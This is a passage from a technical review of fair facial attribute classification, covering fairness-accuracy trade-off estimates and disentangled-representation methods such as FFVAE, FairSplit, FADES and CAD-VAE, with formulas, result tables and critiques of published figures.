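One test used CelebA's "high cheekbones" label, with four protected groups defined by gender and age. For equalized odds, the label-space curve was almost flat at 100% accuracy. The data-space curve was about 20 points lower under a loose fairness requirement and about 40 points lower under a strict one. Equalized odds thus doesn't reduce an ideal classifier's accuracy, but tightening the requirement appears to lower the accuracy of a classifier that works from these images by around 20 points. Label noise probably explains part of the gap between the curves,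 since the two annotators in Wu and colleagues' study disagreed about high cheekbones on half of the images.

A second test, predicting gender on FairFace with seven race groups as the protected attribute, found no trade-off. Existing methods still fell short of the estimated limit on both measures:

| | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training (ARL) | 91.6% | 3.0 points |
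| Adversarial training (OptNet-ARL) | 93.4% | 2.3 points |
| Dependence penalty (FairHSIC) | 93.4% | 2.1 points |
| Data-space estimate | 97.9% | 1.1 points |

On CelebA, ARL covered the full range of fairness levels but gave the most erratic results. K-T_Opt came closest to the data-space curve and was the most stable, but it could not reach every level of fairness. U-FaTE, which estimates the curve, takes its dependence measure and solver from K-T_Opt, so K-T_Opt's closeness to the curve does not independently confirm it.

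Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared more than 1,000 pretrained models with the curves. Over 100 were CLIP models, which classified images by matching them to text, without training on the task. These models were inaccurate at predicting high cheekbones and fell far from the data-space curve. They were much more accurate on FairFace, but the more accurate ones tended to be less fair.

The other 900 or so were networks pretrained on labeled images, and the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each one's embeddings. The more accurate of these models also tended to be fairer, with smaller equalized odds gaps. On CelebA the best of them reached the data-space curve, but only where unfairness was high, with equalized odds gaps above 11 points and parity gaps above 20. On FairFace a few exceeded the curve, which the researchers attribute to the additional images in those models'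 pretraining data.

The estimated curve could also be too low, since U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best solution. But the researchers estimated the curves from every available image, without setting any aside for testing, which pushes the estimate upward. A method tested on new images may therefore fall short of the curve only because new images are harder. The curves help show whether a task has a serious trade-off, but a gap of a few points is weak evidence that a method is deficient.

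Chance differences between test sets add more uncertainty. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) evaluated one model on two samples from COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending. At accuracies between 62% and 66%, the model looked less fair on one sample than on the other. Someone who thought the two results came from different methods would have wrongly concluded that one method was worse.

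Their remedy is to put a confidence interval around the curve. They train a single network that takes the fairness weight λ as an extra input, so it can produce the whole curve without retraining, and they use separate data to calculate the uncertainty. One of their formulas gives the margin of error for accuracy on n test images:

margin = √( ln(2/α) / 2n )

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, which gives a margin of about 3 percentage points for 2,000 images and 1 point for CelebA's test set of 19,962. Margins for fairness gaps are wider because each group has only some of the images. If a method is less fair than every value in the interval at its level of accuracy, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a better method probably exists.

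Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the best possible curve without using the images at all. They need each person's group and a soft label, which is the probability that the person's label is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier predicts positive whenever this probability is at least 50%. With a demographic parity requirement, the best classifier uses a different threshold for each group:

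threshold = ½ ± λ / (2 × the group's share of the population)

The plus sign applies to the group that would otherwise receive more positive predictions. In the running example each group's share is one half, so λ = 0.1 gives a threshold of 60% for women and 40% for men. A woman with a 55% chance of a positive label therefore receives a negative prediction, which raises the chance of error from 45% to 55%. Parity reduces accuracy only slightly when many people are close to the threshold, which may be why Zhao and Gordon could nearly close the gap on Adult with a 2-point increase in summed error. If every label were certain, each changed prediction would be an error.

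Sharma and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, on small photographs that many people had labeled, and on Adult. Their estimated curve had lower error than every competing method except MIFPO, which they say optimizes a different lower bound. The thresholds depend on knowing each person's group, so a classifier without that information may be unable to reach the curve. None of the tests used faces, and CelebA has only one label per attribute for each image. Its soft labels would have to come from a trained model, as they did for Adult, and for an attribute such as "attractive" the model would need to estimate how often annotators disagree.

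## Splitting a representation into task and protected parts

Training an encoder to discard gender can also destroy task information entangled with it. Disentanglement tries to avoid this by training a model to keep both kinds of information in separate parts of its embedding, called latent codes, so that a classifier can use the task code and ignore the protected one. The approach grew out of autoencoders, which learn to compress images and rebuild them.

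### Autoencoders and total correlation

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list alone. Training needs no labels, because the goal is to reproduce the original image. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder produces a mean and a standard deviation for each entry of the code, and the model draws the entry at random from the corresponding bell curve. Training minimizes

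loss = reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the distribution of codes for image x. The prior, p(z), is fixed, and each entry of the code independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 adds 2 to the loss. If the encoder gave every entry a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image, the KL term would be zero, but the codes would be pure noise and the decoder could not reconstruct the images from them. Training therefore keeps information in the code only when it lowers the reconstruction loss by more than it raises the KL term.

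A variant called β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number above 1, which pushes the codes closer to the prior and its independent entries. Later methods penalize dependence between the entries directly, using the total correlation:

total correlation = KL( q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d) )

Here q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the product is what that distribution would be if the entries were independent. With two entries, total correlation is their mutual information.

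Nobody can compute these distributions exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate the total correlation by shuffling. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, describe the procedure:

1. Encode a batch of images.
2. Copy the codes and shuffle each entry separately among the images. Every entry keeps the same set of values, but the combinations are now random.
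3. Train a discriminator to estimate the probability d that a code is real and not shuffled.
4. Average log( d / (1 − d) ) over the real codes.

Suppose half of the real codes are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Shuffling makes all four combinations equally common. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) are then twice as common among real codes as among shuffled ones, so the best discriminator gives each a probability d = 2/3 of being real. The ratio d / (1 − d) is 2, whose base-2 logarithm is 1, so the total correlation is one bit. Training the encoder to lower this estimate is a form of adversarial training, and a weak discriminator can miss dependence just as a weak adversary can.

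### FFVAE and removable protected entries

Creager and colleagues used total correlation in a model called the flexibly fair VAE (FFVAE). Its latent code has a separate entry b for each protected attribute and a block z for everything else. Training maximizes

reconstruction + α × prediction of the attributes − γ × total correlation − KL to the prior

The prediction term trains each protected entry to predict its own attribute, using the entry itself as the score. The total correlation term penalizes dependence among the protected entries and between them and z. Entries within z may still depend on each other, since nobody needs to remove them separately.

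To make predictions fair by gender, a designer deletes the gender entry in the representation or replaces it with noise. For fairness by gender and age together, the designer deletes both entries. One trained encoder therefore works for many combinations of groups, and it needs group labels only during training.

Creager and colleagues first tested this on synthetic images of white shapes, in which shape and horizontal position were correlated. They deleted the entry for shape from the code and trained a classifier to predict position from the rest. This almost eliminated the demographic parity gap with very little loss of accuracy, whereas β-VAE and the other methods they tried reduced the gap by no more than about 5 points. Raising α also made shape harder to predict from the rest of the code, so giving an attribute a clear place in the code helped keep it out of the other entries.

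On CelebA, Creager and colleagues treated "Male", "Chubby" and "Eyeglasses" as protected attributes and predicted heavy makeup for subgroups defined by one or two of them. Neither FFVAE nor β-VAE was consistently better, and FFVAE found no solution with a small parity gap for people who were neither chubby nor wearing glasses. The shuffling estimate did not scale well to these images, so the researchers replaced it with a direct but biased estimate.

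They also found that training the final classifier on the encoder's means instead of its random samples raised accuracy but made the parity gap much wider. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) offer a likely explanation in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In most of the methods they tested, stronger regularization made the entries of the sampled codes less dependent on one another but the entries of the means more dependent. The noise hides the dependence without removing it, which is also why gender could be recovered from FairNVT by averaging 50 noisy embeddings.

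### Orthogonal codes

In *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations*, Sarhan, Navab and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid adversarial estimates of independence. Their encoder produces a target code and a protected code, each with its own prior. In the two-dimensional version, the target code's prior is centered on (1, 0) and the protected code's on (0, 1). These centers are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero. An additional loss trains the encoder so that a classifier given the target code assigns equal probability to every protected group.

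Orthogonality constrains only the directions of the codes, so two orthogonal codes can still be dependent, with one helping to predict the other. Suppose the target code is (t, 0) and the protected code is (0, s), with t = s = 1 for every woman and t = s = −1 for every man. The two codes are orthogonal for every image, yet gender can be predicted perfectly from either one. Separating the centers of the priors doesn't help, because moving every target code by the same amount doesn't change what can be predicted from the codes.

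Sarhan and colleagues acknowledge that orthogonality alone does not enforce independence. When they removed parts of their method, the orthogonal priors and the additional loss each usually achieved little without the other. Training a second code to predict the protected attribute, with no constraint between the codes, reduced leakage on three of their five datasets.

One test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The target was whether a picture showed something living, and the protected attribute was its exact class. Accuracy on the target was 97.3%, compared with 97.8% for plain training. A fresh probe identified the class from the target code 19.1% of the time, down from 23.4%. This is about as low as possible for a code that recovers the target, because six of the classes are living and four are not, so knowing only the target label is enough to guess the class correctly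 20% of the time.

Jang and Wang later compared FFVAE and orthogonal priors on faces, with gender as the protected attribute:

| Task and method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling (CelebA), FFVAE | 89.1% | 7.1 points | 7.5 points |
| Smiling (CelebA), orthogonal priors | 88.5% | 10.1 points | 3.8 points |
| Over 35 (UTKFace), FFVAE | 76.7% | 20.6 points | 27.1 points |
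| Over 35 (UTKFace), orthogonal priors | 73.7% | 21.2 points | 16.7 points |

Orthogonal priors gave smaller equalized odds gaps, and FFVAE gave higher accuracy and slightly smaller parity gaps. Jang and Wang tuned each method for the smallest equalized odds gap. They did not include a plain training baseline, so the table doesn't show how much either method improved on it.

### What a model can separate without labels

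FFVAE and the orthogonal method both need group labels for training. Locatello and colleagues proved that models cannot, in general, find factors such as gender and hair length from images alone, although early disentanglement researchers had hoped they could. Any set of two or more independent factors can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new variables that each depend on every original factor but together have exactly the same distribution as the originals.

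Two independent bell curves, z₁ and z₂, show how this can happen. Define

u = (z₁ + z₂) / √2 and v = (z₁ − z₂) / √2

Like z₁ and z₂, u and v are independent and follow bell curves with the same mean and spread. A decoder that first undoes the mixing produces the same images from u and v as the original decoder does from z₁ and z₂. If z₁ stood for gender presentation and z₂ for hair length, u and v would each combine the two, and nobody could tell from the images which description was correct. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even unlimited data would not help.

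The theorem covers arbitrary data. Real images may have structure that favors the right solution, but relying on it proved unreliable in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets and found that the random seed and hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of method. They also could not identify the good models without labels.

Correlated factors make the problem worse. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) proved that if the factors are dependent but the model's prior treats the entries of its code as independent, the model can match the data perfectly only if its code mixes the factors. In the running example, a model with separate, independent entries for gender and label would generate positive men 25% of the time, but positive men make up only 15% of the data. This mismatch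 worsens the fit, so training favors mixing the two factors.

Träuble and colleagues tested this in a study of 4,260 models. In one dataset of synthetic scenes, they correlated an object's size with the viewing angle. Under strong correlation, one entry in the code typically changed size and angle together, and another captured departures from the usual pairing. Their entanglement score for this pair rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.38 at the strongest correlation, while the typical score for other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. When they treated one of the two factors as protected, the codes also became less fair as the correlation grew.

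A small number of labels corrected much of the mixing. With 100 labeled images, a linear regression from the two mixed entries to the true factors lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. Training on pairs of images that differed in a single factor often separated the factors perfectly, even without labels showing which factor had changed. Such pairs are easy to make with synthetic objects, but Träuble and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to change a person's sex or race without changing anything else.

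Researchers have since moved from defining disentanglement as independence to defining it as recovering the true factors, which may be dependent (*Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, 2025). In *Mechanistic Independence*, Matthes, Han and Shen (2025) identify factors by how they act on the image instead of how often they occur together. They prove that, under several conditions on how factors act, a model can recover groups of factors even when they are correlated. The guarantee in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) requires both a geometric condition and independence, so it fails when the factors are dependent. The paper suggests labels as a natural remedy.

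Recovering the true factors does not by itself make a classifier fair. A model could store body height and foot length in separate entries, but the entries would still be correlated because tall people tend to have longer feet.

### FairSplit

Shkabrii and colleagues' FairSplit splits the embedding of an ordinary classifier and doesn't use a decoder. A mask assigns each entry of the embedding to one of two parts. The classifier uses only the prediction part (the "Fair Space" in the paper), while the protected part (the "Sensitive Space") can hold information about gender. The mask changes during training, so nobody has to choose the size of either part in advance.

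Training combines three losses. One is the usual classification loss. Another pulls entries in the prediction part towards the average for their target label, and entries in the protected part towards the average for their group. The last one controls dependence on the protected attribute:

ρ_f × HSIC(prediction part, A) − ρ_s × HSIC(protected part, A)

Minimizing this pushes dependence down in the prediction part and up in the protected part. HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion, compares every pair of images in a batch. It is large when images with similar embeddings tend to belong to the same group:

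HSIC = trace( K H S H ) / (n − 1)²

K contains the similarities between embeddings, S records which images belong to the same group, H subtracts averages, and n is the number of images. The similarity function is called a kernel. A linear kernel detects only differences between the groups' averages, so it would miss the dependence in the earlier embedding that was 0 for every woman and −1 or +1 for men. FairSplit trains with a Gaussian kernel, which detects any kind of dependence given enough data.

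The mask has a simple formula. For entry j, let V_y be how much the entry varies among images with the same target label, and V_s how much it varies among images of the same group. FairSplit chooses the mask value b between 0 and 1 that minimizes

b² V_y + (1 − b)² V_s

Setting the derivative to zero gives

b = V_s / ( V_y + V_s )

An entry goes into the prediction part, which the classifier may use, if b is above one half. For example, an entry that varies by 2 within target labels and by 6 within groups has b = 6/8 = 0.75, so it is included. The rule keeps entries whose variation the target label explains better than the group does. A shared feature such as makeup can meet this condition and still reveal a lot about gender, so the mask cannot replace the HSIC penalty.

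Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a bound on unfairness:

gap in average scores ≤ c × B × √(k × d) × √HSIC(prediction part, A)

Here B is the largest weight in the final layer, k is the number of target classes, d is the number of entries in the prediction part, and c grows as the smallest group becomes rarer. The proof works because a linear layer can only combine differences that already exist between the groups' average embeddings. Fewer entries and smaller weights limit how large their combined effect can be.

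The theorem covers only linear final layers and uses HSIC with a linear kernel. It bounds the difference between the groups' average scores, not the gap in predicted labels, and two groups with the same average score can have different shares above the threshold. The bound was 2.4 times the actual difference in scores on CelebA and 14.3 times on COMPAS, where the smallest group was 5% of the data.

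For CelebA's "attractive" label, the researchers added the parts of the method one at a time:

| Version | Parity gap | Average precision | Entries used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 52.8 points | 84.5% | 512 |
| HSIC penalty, no protected part | 26.6 points | 80.7% | 512 |
| Mask added, no losses on the protected part | 22.2 points | 80.1% | 391 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 points | 80.4% | 334 |

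The HSIC penalty alone accounts for 26.2 points of the 34.5-point drop in the gap. Splitting the embedding contributed the other 8.3 points with almost no further loss of precision. Without the penalty on the prediction part, the split failed and the gap was 51.7 points.

FairSplit also lowered the sum of the differences between women and men in true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) from 75.0 to 5.2 points. The remaining parity gap of 18.3 points is consistent with this, because when both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the parity gap equals the base-rate gap times (TPR − FPR). With a base-rate gap of 40 points, the parity gap would be 18.3 points if the TPR exceeded the FPR by about 46 points.

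The method depends on good group labels. The parity gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the labels were missing, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong. The split can carry over to a related task. Shkabrii and colleagues trained it to predict high cheekbones from frozen CLIP features, then trained a new linear layer on the same prediction part to recognize young people, without gender labels. This gave a parity gap of 9.1 points and an average precision of 93.1%, compared with 21.4 points and 96.5% under plain training.

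Gender was still recoverable from the part that the classifier used. For the "attractive" model, probes had these accuracies, averaged over women and men:

| Embedding given to the probe | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full embedding, plain training | 85.7% | – |
| Prediction part, FairSplit | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| Protected part, FairSplit | 94.8% | – |

Even the linear probe did slightly better on FairSplit's prediction part than on the ordinary embedding. On frozen CLIP features, linear probes recovered gender from the prediction part only 50% to 64% of the time, but non-linear probes still reached 89% to 97%. According to the paper, the method reduces linear dependence but does not remove gender entirely. The lower parity gap therefore depends partly on the classifier trained on top. With a non-linear final layer, the gap on CelebA was 23.1 points, larger than with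 a linear one but far below the 53.7 points of plain training with the same non-linear layer.

### Why two codes cannot meet every goal

Jang and Wang argue that the usual goals of a two-part split contradict each other. Their argument has four premises:

1. The task code recovers the target label Y.
2. The protected code recovers the protected attribute A.
3. The two codes are independent.
4. Y and A are dependent.

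If the codes are independent, anything computed from one is independent of anything computed from the other. By premises 1 and 2, Y can be computed from the task code and A from the protected code, so Y and A would have to be independent, which contradicts premise 4. In the running example, Y and A share 0.12 bits of information, so codes that recover them must share at least 0.12 bits. Once the codes share only that much, raising the penalty on total correlation further can only make the task code worse at recovering Y or the protected code worse at recovering A.

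The argument requires perfect recovery. When Y and A are only weakly dependent, a small loss of accuracy is enough to avoid the contradiction. The loss is large in the running example, where a classifier that uses the task code can be at most 80% accurate if the protected code recovers gender exactly and the codes are independent.

Weakening premise 2 instead can make a model look fair when it isn't. In the running example, a task code could recover every label and still be independent of a protected code that predicts gender correctly 80% of the time. The total correlation between the codes would be zero, but the classifier's parity gap would be 40 points. Independence between the codes guarantees parity only if the protected code captures the attribute completely.

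FFVAE drops premise 1. Its encoder never receives the target label, and a strong penalty on total correlation removes the part of the label that is correlated with gender. With a weaker penalty, premise 3 fails instead. Sarhan and colleagues drop premise 3 by requiring orthogonality instead of independence. On CIFAR-10, their target code still revealed about as much about the protected class as the target label does.

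FairSplit doesn't require its two parts to be independent of each other, but it pushes the prediction part towards independence from gender, which leads to the same conflict. Premises 1 and 3 hold only partly for FairSplit, since average precision fell by 4.1 points and gender remained recoverable. Premise 3 doesn't hold at all for the corrected codes in Träuble and colleagues' study, because separate entries for correlated factors remain correlated.

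Resampling the images so that Y and A are independent removes premise 4, but only for the resampled data. Adding a third code for the information that Y and A share drops premise 1, because the task code no longer has to recover Y by itself.

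## Giving the shared information a part of its own

Makeup helps predict both gender and the label "attractive". Storing this information in the task code reveals gender, but storing it in the protected code keeps the classifier from using it. Several models therefore add an overlap code for information that the label and the protected attribute share. Some also have a fourth code for whatever else the decoder needs to rebuild the image, such as the background. The designer can use the overlap code, discard it, or try to remove the protected information before using it.

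### Cleaning the overlap for reuse

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, clean the overlap and then use it. Their autoencoder has a task code, a protected code and an overlap code, each with 20 numbers. Training combines four goals:

- The decoder rebuilds the image from all three codes.
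- A total correlation penalty discourages dependence between the codes.
- One classifier predicts the target label from the task code, and another predicts the protected attribute from the protected code.
- Two adversaries do the reverse, predicting the protected attribute from the task code and the target label from the protected code, while the encoder learns to make them fail.

The loss doesn't specify what the overlap code should hold. The adversaries push shared information out of the other two codes, but the decoder still needs it, so it ends up in the overlap code. Because the model has no fourth code, the background may end up there too.

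After training the encoder, the researchers freeze it and discard the protected code. They pass the overlap code through one new layer, which learns to help predict the target while making another adversary fail to predict the protected attribute. The classifier receives the sum of this cleaned code and the task code.

The table shows results for CelebA's "attractive" label, with gender as the protected attribute. The parity gaps are approximate because they combine the published error rates for women and men with the base rates in CelebA's training set.

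| What the classifier receives | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFVAE without its protected entries | 62.2% | 16.6 points | 24 points |
| Task code from a two-code model with the adversaries | 64.1% | 5.7 points | 14 points |
| Task code from the three-code model | 60.3% | 2.1 points | 9 points |
| Task code and raw overlap code | 67.1% | 20.8 points | 32 points |
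| Task code and cleaned overlap code | 64.1% | 4.9 points | 16 points |

Adding the raw overlap code raised accuracy by 6.8 points but made the equalized odds gap ten times as large. Cleaning the code removed most of that unfairness and kept just over half of the accuracy gain. The two-code model with adversaries was just as accurate as the model with the cleaned code, with an equalized odds gap only 0.8 points larger and a slightly smaller parity gap. The overlap code therefore added very little to what the adversaries achieved without it.

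These classifiers are also weak. On UTKFace, the full method predicted whether someone was under 35 with 54.1% accuracy on a balanced test set, where guessing would score 50%, so its equalized odds gap of 2.9 points is little evidence of fairness. *SHASAM* (Majee and Iyer, 2026) reports that the same method was much more accurate at predicting the label "attractive", at 76.9%, but had a gap of 15.1 points. Plain training reached 79.6% accuracy with a gap of 27.8 points. SHASAM's own method, which has no overlap code, reached 81.3% with a gap of 5.5 points by training on difficult examples, such as photographs with the same label but from the other group.

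### Conditional mutual information in FADES

Jang and Wang's FADES has all four codes. Some earlier methods required a designer to list which features gender influences, such as makeup and moustaches, and which it does not, such as age. FADES needs only the target label and protected attribute of each training image. During training, it predicts the label from the task and overlap codes, and the protected attribute from the protected and overlap codes.

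The aim is that, for images with the same overlap code, the predicted label should give no further information about gender. Conditional mutual information measures how far a model is from this:

I(Ŷ; A | R) = H(Ŷ | R) − H(Ŷ | A, R)

Here R is the overlap code and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the uncertainty about the prediction given only the overlap code, and the second is the uncertainty given both the overlap code and gender. The difference is zero exactly when the prediction and gender are independent given the overlap code.

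Estimating this directly would take many images with the same overlap code, which a dataset does not have. FADES creates the combinations it needs by regrouping the codes in a batch:

1. Take the overlap code of one image.
2. Pair it with the task code of every image in the batch and average the predicted probabilities.
3. Do the same with only the women's task codes, then with only the men's.
4. Compute the entropies of these averages and subtract.

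Suppose the average probability of a positive label is 0.8 with the women's task codes and 0.4 with the men's. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the overall average is 0.6, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The entropies for the two groups are 0.72 and 0.97 bits, or 0.85 on average, so the penalty is the difference, 0.12 bits. FADES also computes the reverse, grouping the protected codes by target label, and averages the two results. Mixing codes from different images makes sense only if the task code does not depend on the overlap code, so FADES also penalizes total correlation, using the same kind of discriminator as FFVAE.

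A penalty of zero does not guarantee fair decisions, because the calculation compares only average probabilities. Suppose every woman's task code gives a probability of 0.6, while half the men's give 0.9 and the other half give 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero. But a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would mark all the women as positive and only half the men. The total correlation penalty would rule this out only if the protected code recorded gender completely by itself, which FADES does not require.

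The conditional mutual information is also zero if the overlap code absorbs everything about both the label and gender, because no uncertainty then remains to explain. To prevent this, FADES adds another term to the loss:

−β × ( H(Ŷ | R) + H(Â | R) )

The new term rewards the model when the overlap code alone leaves both predictions uncertain. On UTKFace, a weight β of 0.5 worked best. At higher weights the fairness gap grew, and Jang and Wang suspect that the shared information was moving back into the other two codes. The term also works against the main penalty, which is meant to reduce H(Ŷ | R).

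### Conditional independence and common causes

If the label and the protected attribute are independent given the overlap code, it doesn't follow that the overlap code is their only common cause, or that the task and protected codes must be independent, although Jang and Wang argue that both follow.

Suppose the overlap code records only gender. Gender does not vary among people with the same code, so within that group it is trivially independent of the label. But gender does not cause itself, and the code cannot cause anything about the person because the encoder computes it from a photograph.

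The task and protected codes can be independent given the overlap code and still depend on each other without it. Suppose all three codes are copies of one coin toss. Given the overlap code, the other two are fixed and therefore independent. Without it, each completely determines the other. FADES therefore has to rely on its total correlation penalty to make the codes independent, and the penalty's effectiveness is limited by the quality of its discriminator.

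### Opponent classifiers in CAD-VAE

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, keep the four codes but criticize FADES's regrouping as unstable, because the result depends on which images are in the batch. They use two opponent classifiers instead. One predicts the protected attribute from the task code T, and the other predicts the target label from the protected code P. The encoder learns to make the opponents as uncertain as possible by maximizing

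H(Ŷ | P) + H(Â | T)

Ma and colleagues present this as a direct way to minimize conditional mutual information. For the protected code, the quantity they want to be small is

I(Ŷ; P | R) = H(Ŷ | R) − H(Ŷ | P, R)

They treat the first term as a constant, which leaves −H(Ŷ | P, R) to minimize. They then replace this with −H(Ŷ | P), which the opponent can estimate. Extra information never increases uncertainty on average, so

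−H(Ŷ | P) ≤ −H(Ŷ | P, R)

The replacement is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information, so making it small need not make the conditional mutual information small. Suppose P and R are independent coin tosses, and the model predicts a positive label when they match. P alone gives no information about the prediction, so H(Ŷ | P) is 1 bit and the loss is at its minimum. But P and R together determine the prediction, so the conditional mutual information is also 1 bit, the highest possible value for a yes-or-no prediction. The first term is also not constant, because training changes the overlap code.

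The loss may still work as ordinary adversarial removal, much like the adversaries Park and colleagues use, but a newly trained probe may then detect information that the adversaries missed.

CAD-VAE also has a relevance term, which is meant to fill the overlap code with shared information and nothing else. Training maximizes

I(Ŷ; Y | R) = H(Ŷ | R) − H(Ŷ | Y, R)

together with the same expression for the protected attribute. To estimate it, Ma and colleagues return to regrouping. They pair one overlap code with the task codes of the whole batch, then with only those of images that have the same true label. The term is large when the overlap code alone leaves the label uncertain but adding a task code typical of the label makes the prediction certain.

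The relevance term can reach its maximum even if the overlap code is empty. If the task code determined the label by itself and positive and negative labels were equally common, the first entropy would be 1 bit and the second zero. So the relevance term cannot ensure that shared information goes into the overlap code. The opponents do that indirectly, by pushing the information out of the task and protected codes while it is still required to predict the labels and rebuild the image.

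### Results on faces

FADES and CAD-VAE both use the overlap code in training, but the final tests use a new classifier trained on the task code alone. Gender is the protected attribute in both tasks below.

| Task and method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smiling (CelebA), FFVAE | 89.1% | 7.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Smiling (CelebA), FADES | 91.8% | 3.2 points | 12.5 points |
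| Smiling (CelebA), CAD-VAE | 93.9% | 2.1 points | 6.5 points |
| Over 35 (UTKFace), FADES | 80.2% | 5.7 points | 10.2 points |
| Over 35 (UTKFace), FADES in Ma and colleagues' paper | 81.2% | 5.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Over 35 (UTKFace), CAD-VAE | 82.8% | 4.5 points | 13.7 points |

FADES was more accurate than FFVAE on smiling and had a smaller equalized odds gap, but its parity gap was larger, so its task code still contains information about gender. On UTKFace, the CAD-VAE paper reports a slightly smaller parity gap for CAD-VAE than for FADES, but CAD-VAE's gap is 3.5 points larger than the one Jang and Wang reported for FADES. A difference of a few points between these methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

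CAD-VAE's parity gap of 6.5 points for smiling is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. As with FairSplit, the parity gap should be close to the base-rate gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates. Here it can differ from that by at most 2.1 points, the size of the equalized odds gap. About half of CelebA's faces are smiling, so 93.9% accuracy means the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about 88 points. The base-rate gap in the test images could then be at most

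(6.5 + 2.1) / 0.88 ≈ 10 points

For FADES on the same task, Ma and colleagues report 91.8% accuracy, an equalized odds gap of 3.4 points and a parity gap of 13.5 points. By the same reasoning, the base-rate gap must be at least (13.5 − 3.4) / 0.84, or about 12 points. The two results cannot both be true of the same images. An earlier version, *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reported a parity gap of 11.2 points and 92.3% accuracy for CAD-VAE, with the same equalized odds gap. Those figures are consistent with the FADES figures, so 11.2 is the more believable parity gap.

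### How hard the tests are

Smiling is an easy test of these methods because it is only weakly related to gender. Plain training had a parity gap of 16.4 points for smiling in Tang and colleagues' experiments, compared with 52.8 points for "attractive" in Shkabrii and colleagues'. The earlier version of CAD-VAE also covers harder CelebA labels:

| Label and method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
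| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blond hair, FADES | 93.0% | 11.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Blond hair, CAD-VAE | 93.9% | 10.5 points | 13.7 points |
| Attractive, FADES | 76.3% | 30.8 points | 34.6 points |
| Attractive, CAD-VAE | 77.3% | 26.8 points | 29.0 points |

For "attractive", both methods leave large gaps even though the classifier never receives the overlap code. Neither paper compares these face results with plain training, so the results do not show how much unfairness the methods removed.

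Researchers sometimes leave out the most entangled labels. Majee and Iyer excluded heavy makeup from their CelebA tests because it was "extremely correlated" with the protected attributes, and said this made the evaluation more reliable. But an overlap code should matter most for such labels.

Label noise also makes small differences in accuracy hard to interpret, such as CAD-VAE's lead of about two points over FADES on smiling. Wu and colleagues' two annotators gave consistent labels at least 95% of the time for only 12 of 40 CelebA attributes, and smiling was not one of them.

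### Colored digits and occupations

Ma and colleagues' hardest controlled test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own color in 95% of the training images, then tested on digits with randomly assigned colors.

| Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap | Parity gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FFVAE | 74.4% | 19.0 points | 21.3 points |
| FADES | 78.2% | 17.4 points | 20.1 points |
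| CAD-VAE | 86.7% | 14.1 points | 16.7 points |

With 70% of the training digits in their usual color, CAD-VAE had reached 98.4% and FADES 97.3%, so the stronger correlation hurt FADES more. This is good evidence that CAD-VAE handles a misleading cue better. However, color has no connection to a digit's shape, so a classifier can discard it without losing useful information. Makeup and baldness are harder to handle because they can be real evidence for the label.

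The researchers also trained CAD-VAE on CLIP embeddings of FACET photographs, which show people in 52 occupations. They reported average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP without further training | 53.5% | 2.8% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP embeddings | 65.5% | 1.2% |
| CAD-VAE | 70.5% | 70.0% |

In the earlier version, worst-group accuracy fell to 20.4% without the opponents' loss and to 24.0% without the relevance term. A worst group only half a point below the average would be surprising if the groups are small, as the 1.2% suggests. Dividing FACET's 32,000 images by occupation and two gender categories would leave about 300 per group. In a group of that size with a true accuracy of 70%, chance would typically shift the measured accuracy by 2.6 points, and the worst of a hundred such groups would be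 much further below the average.

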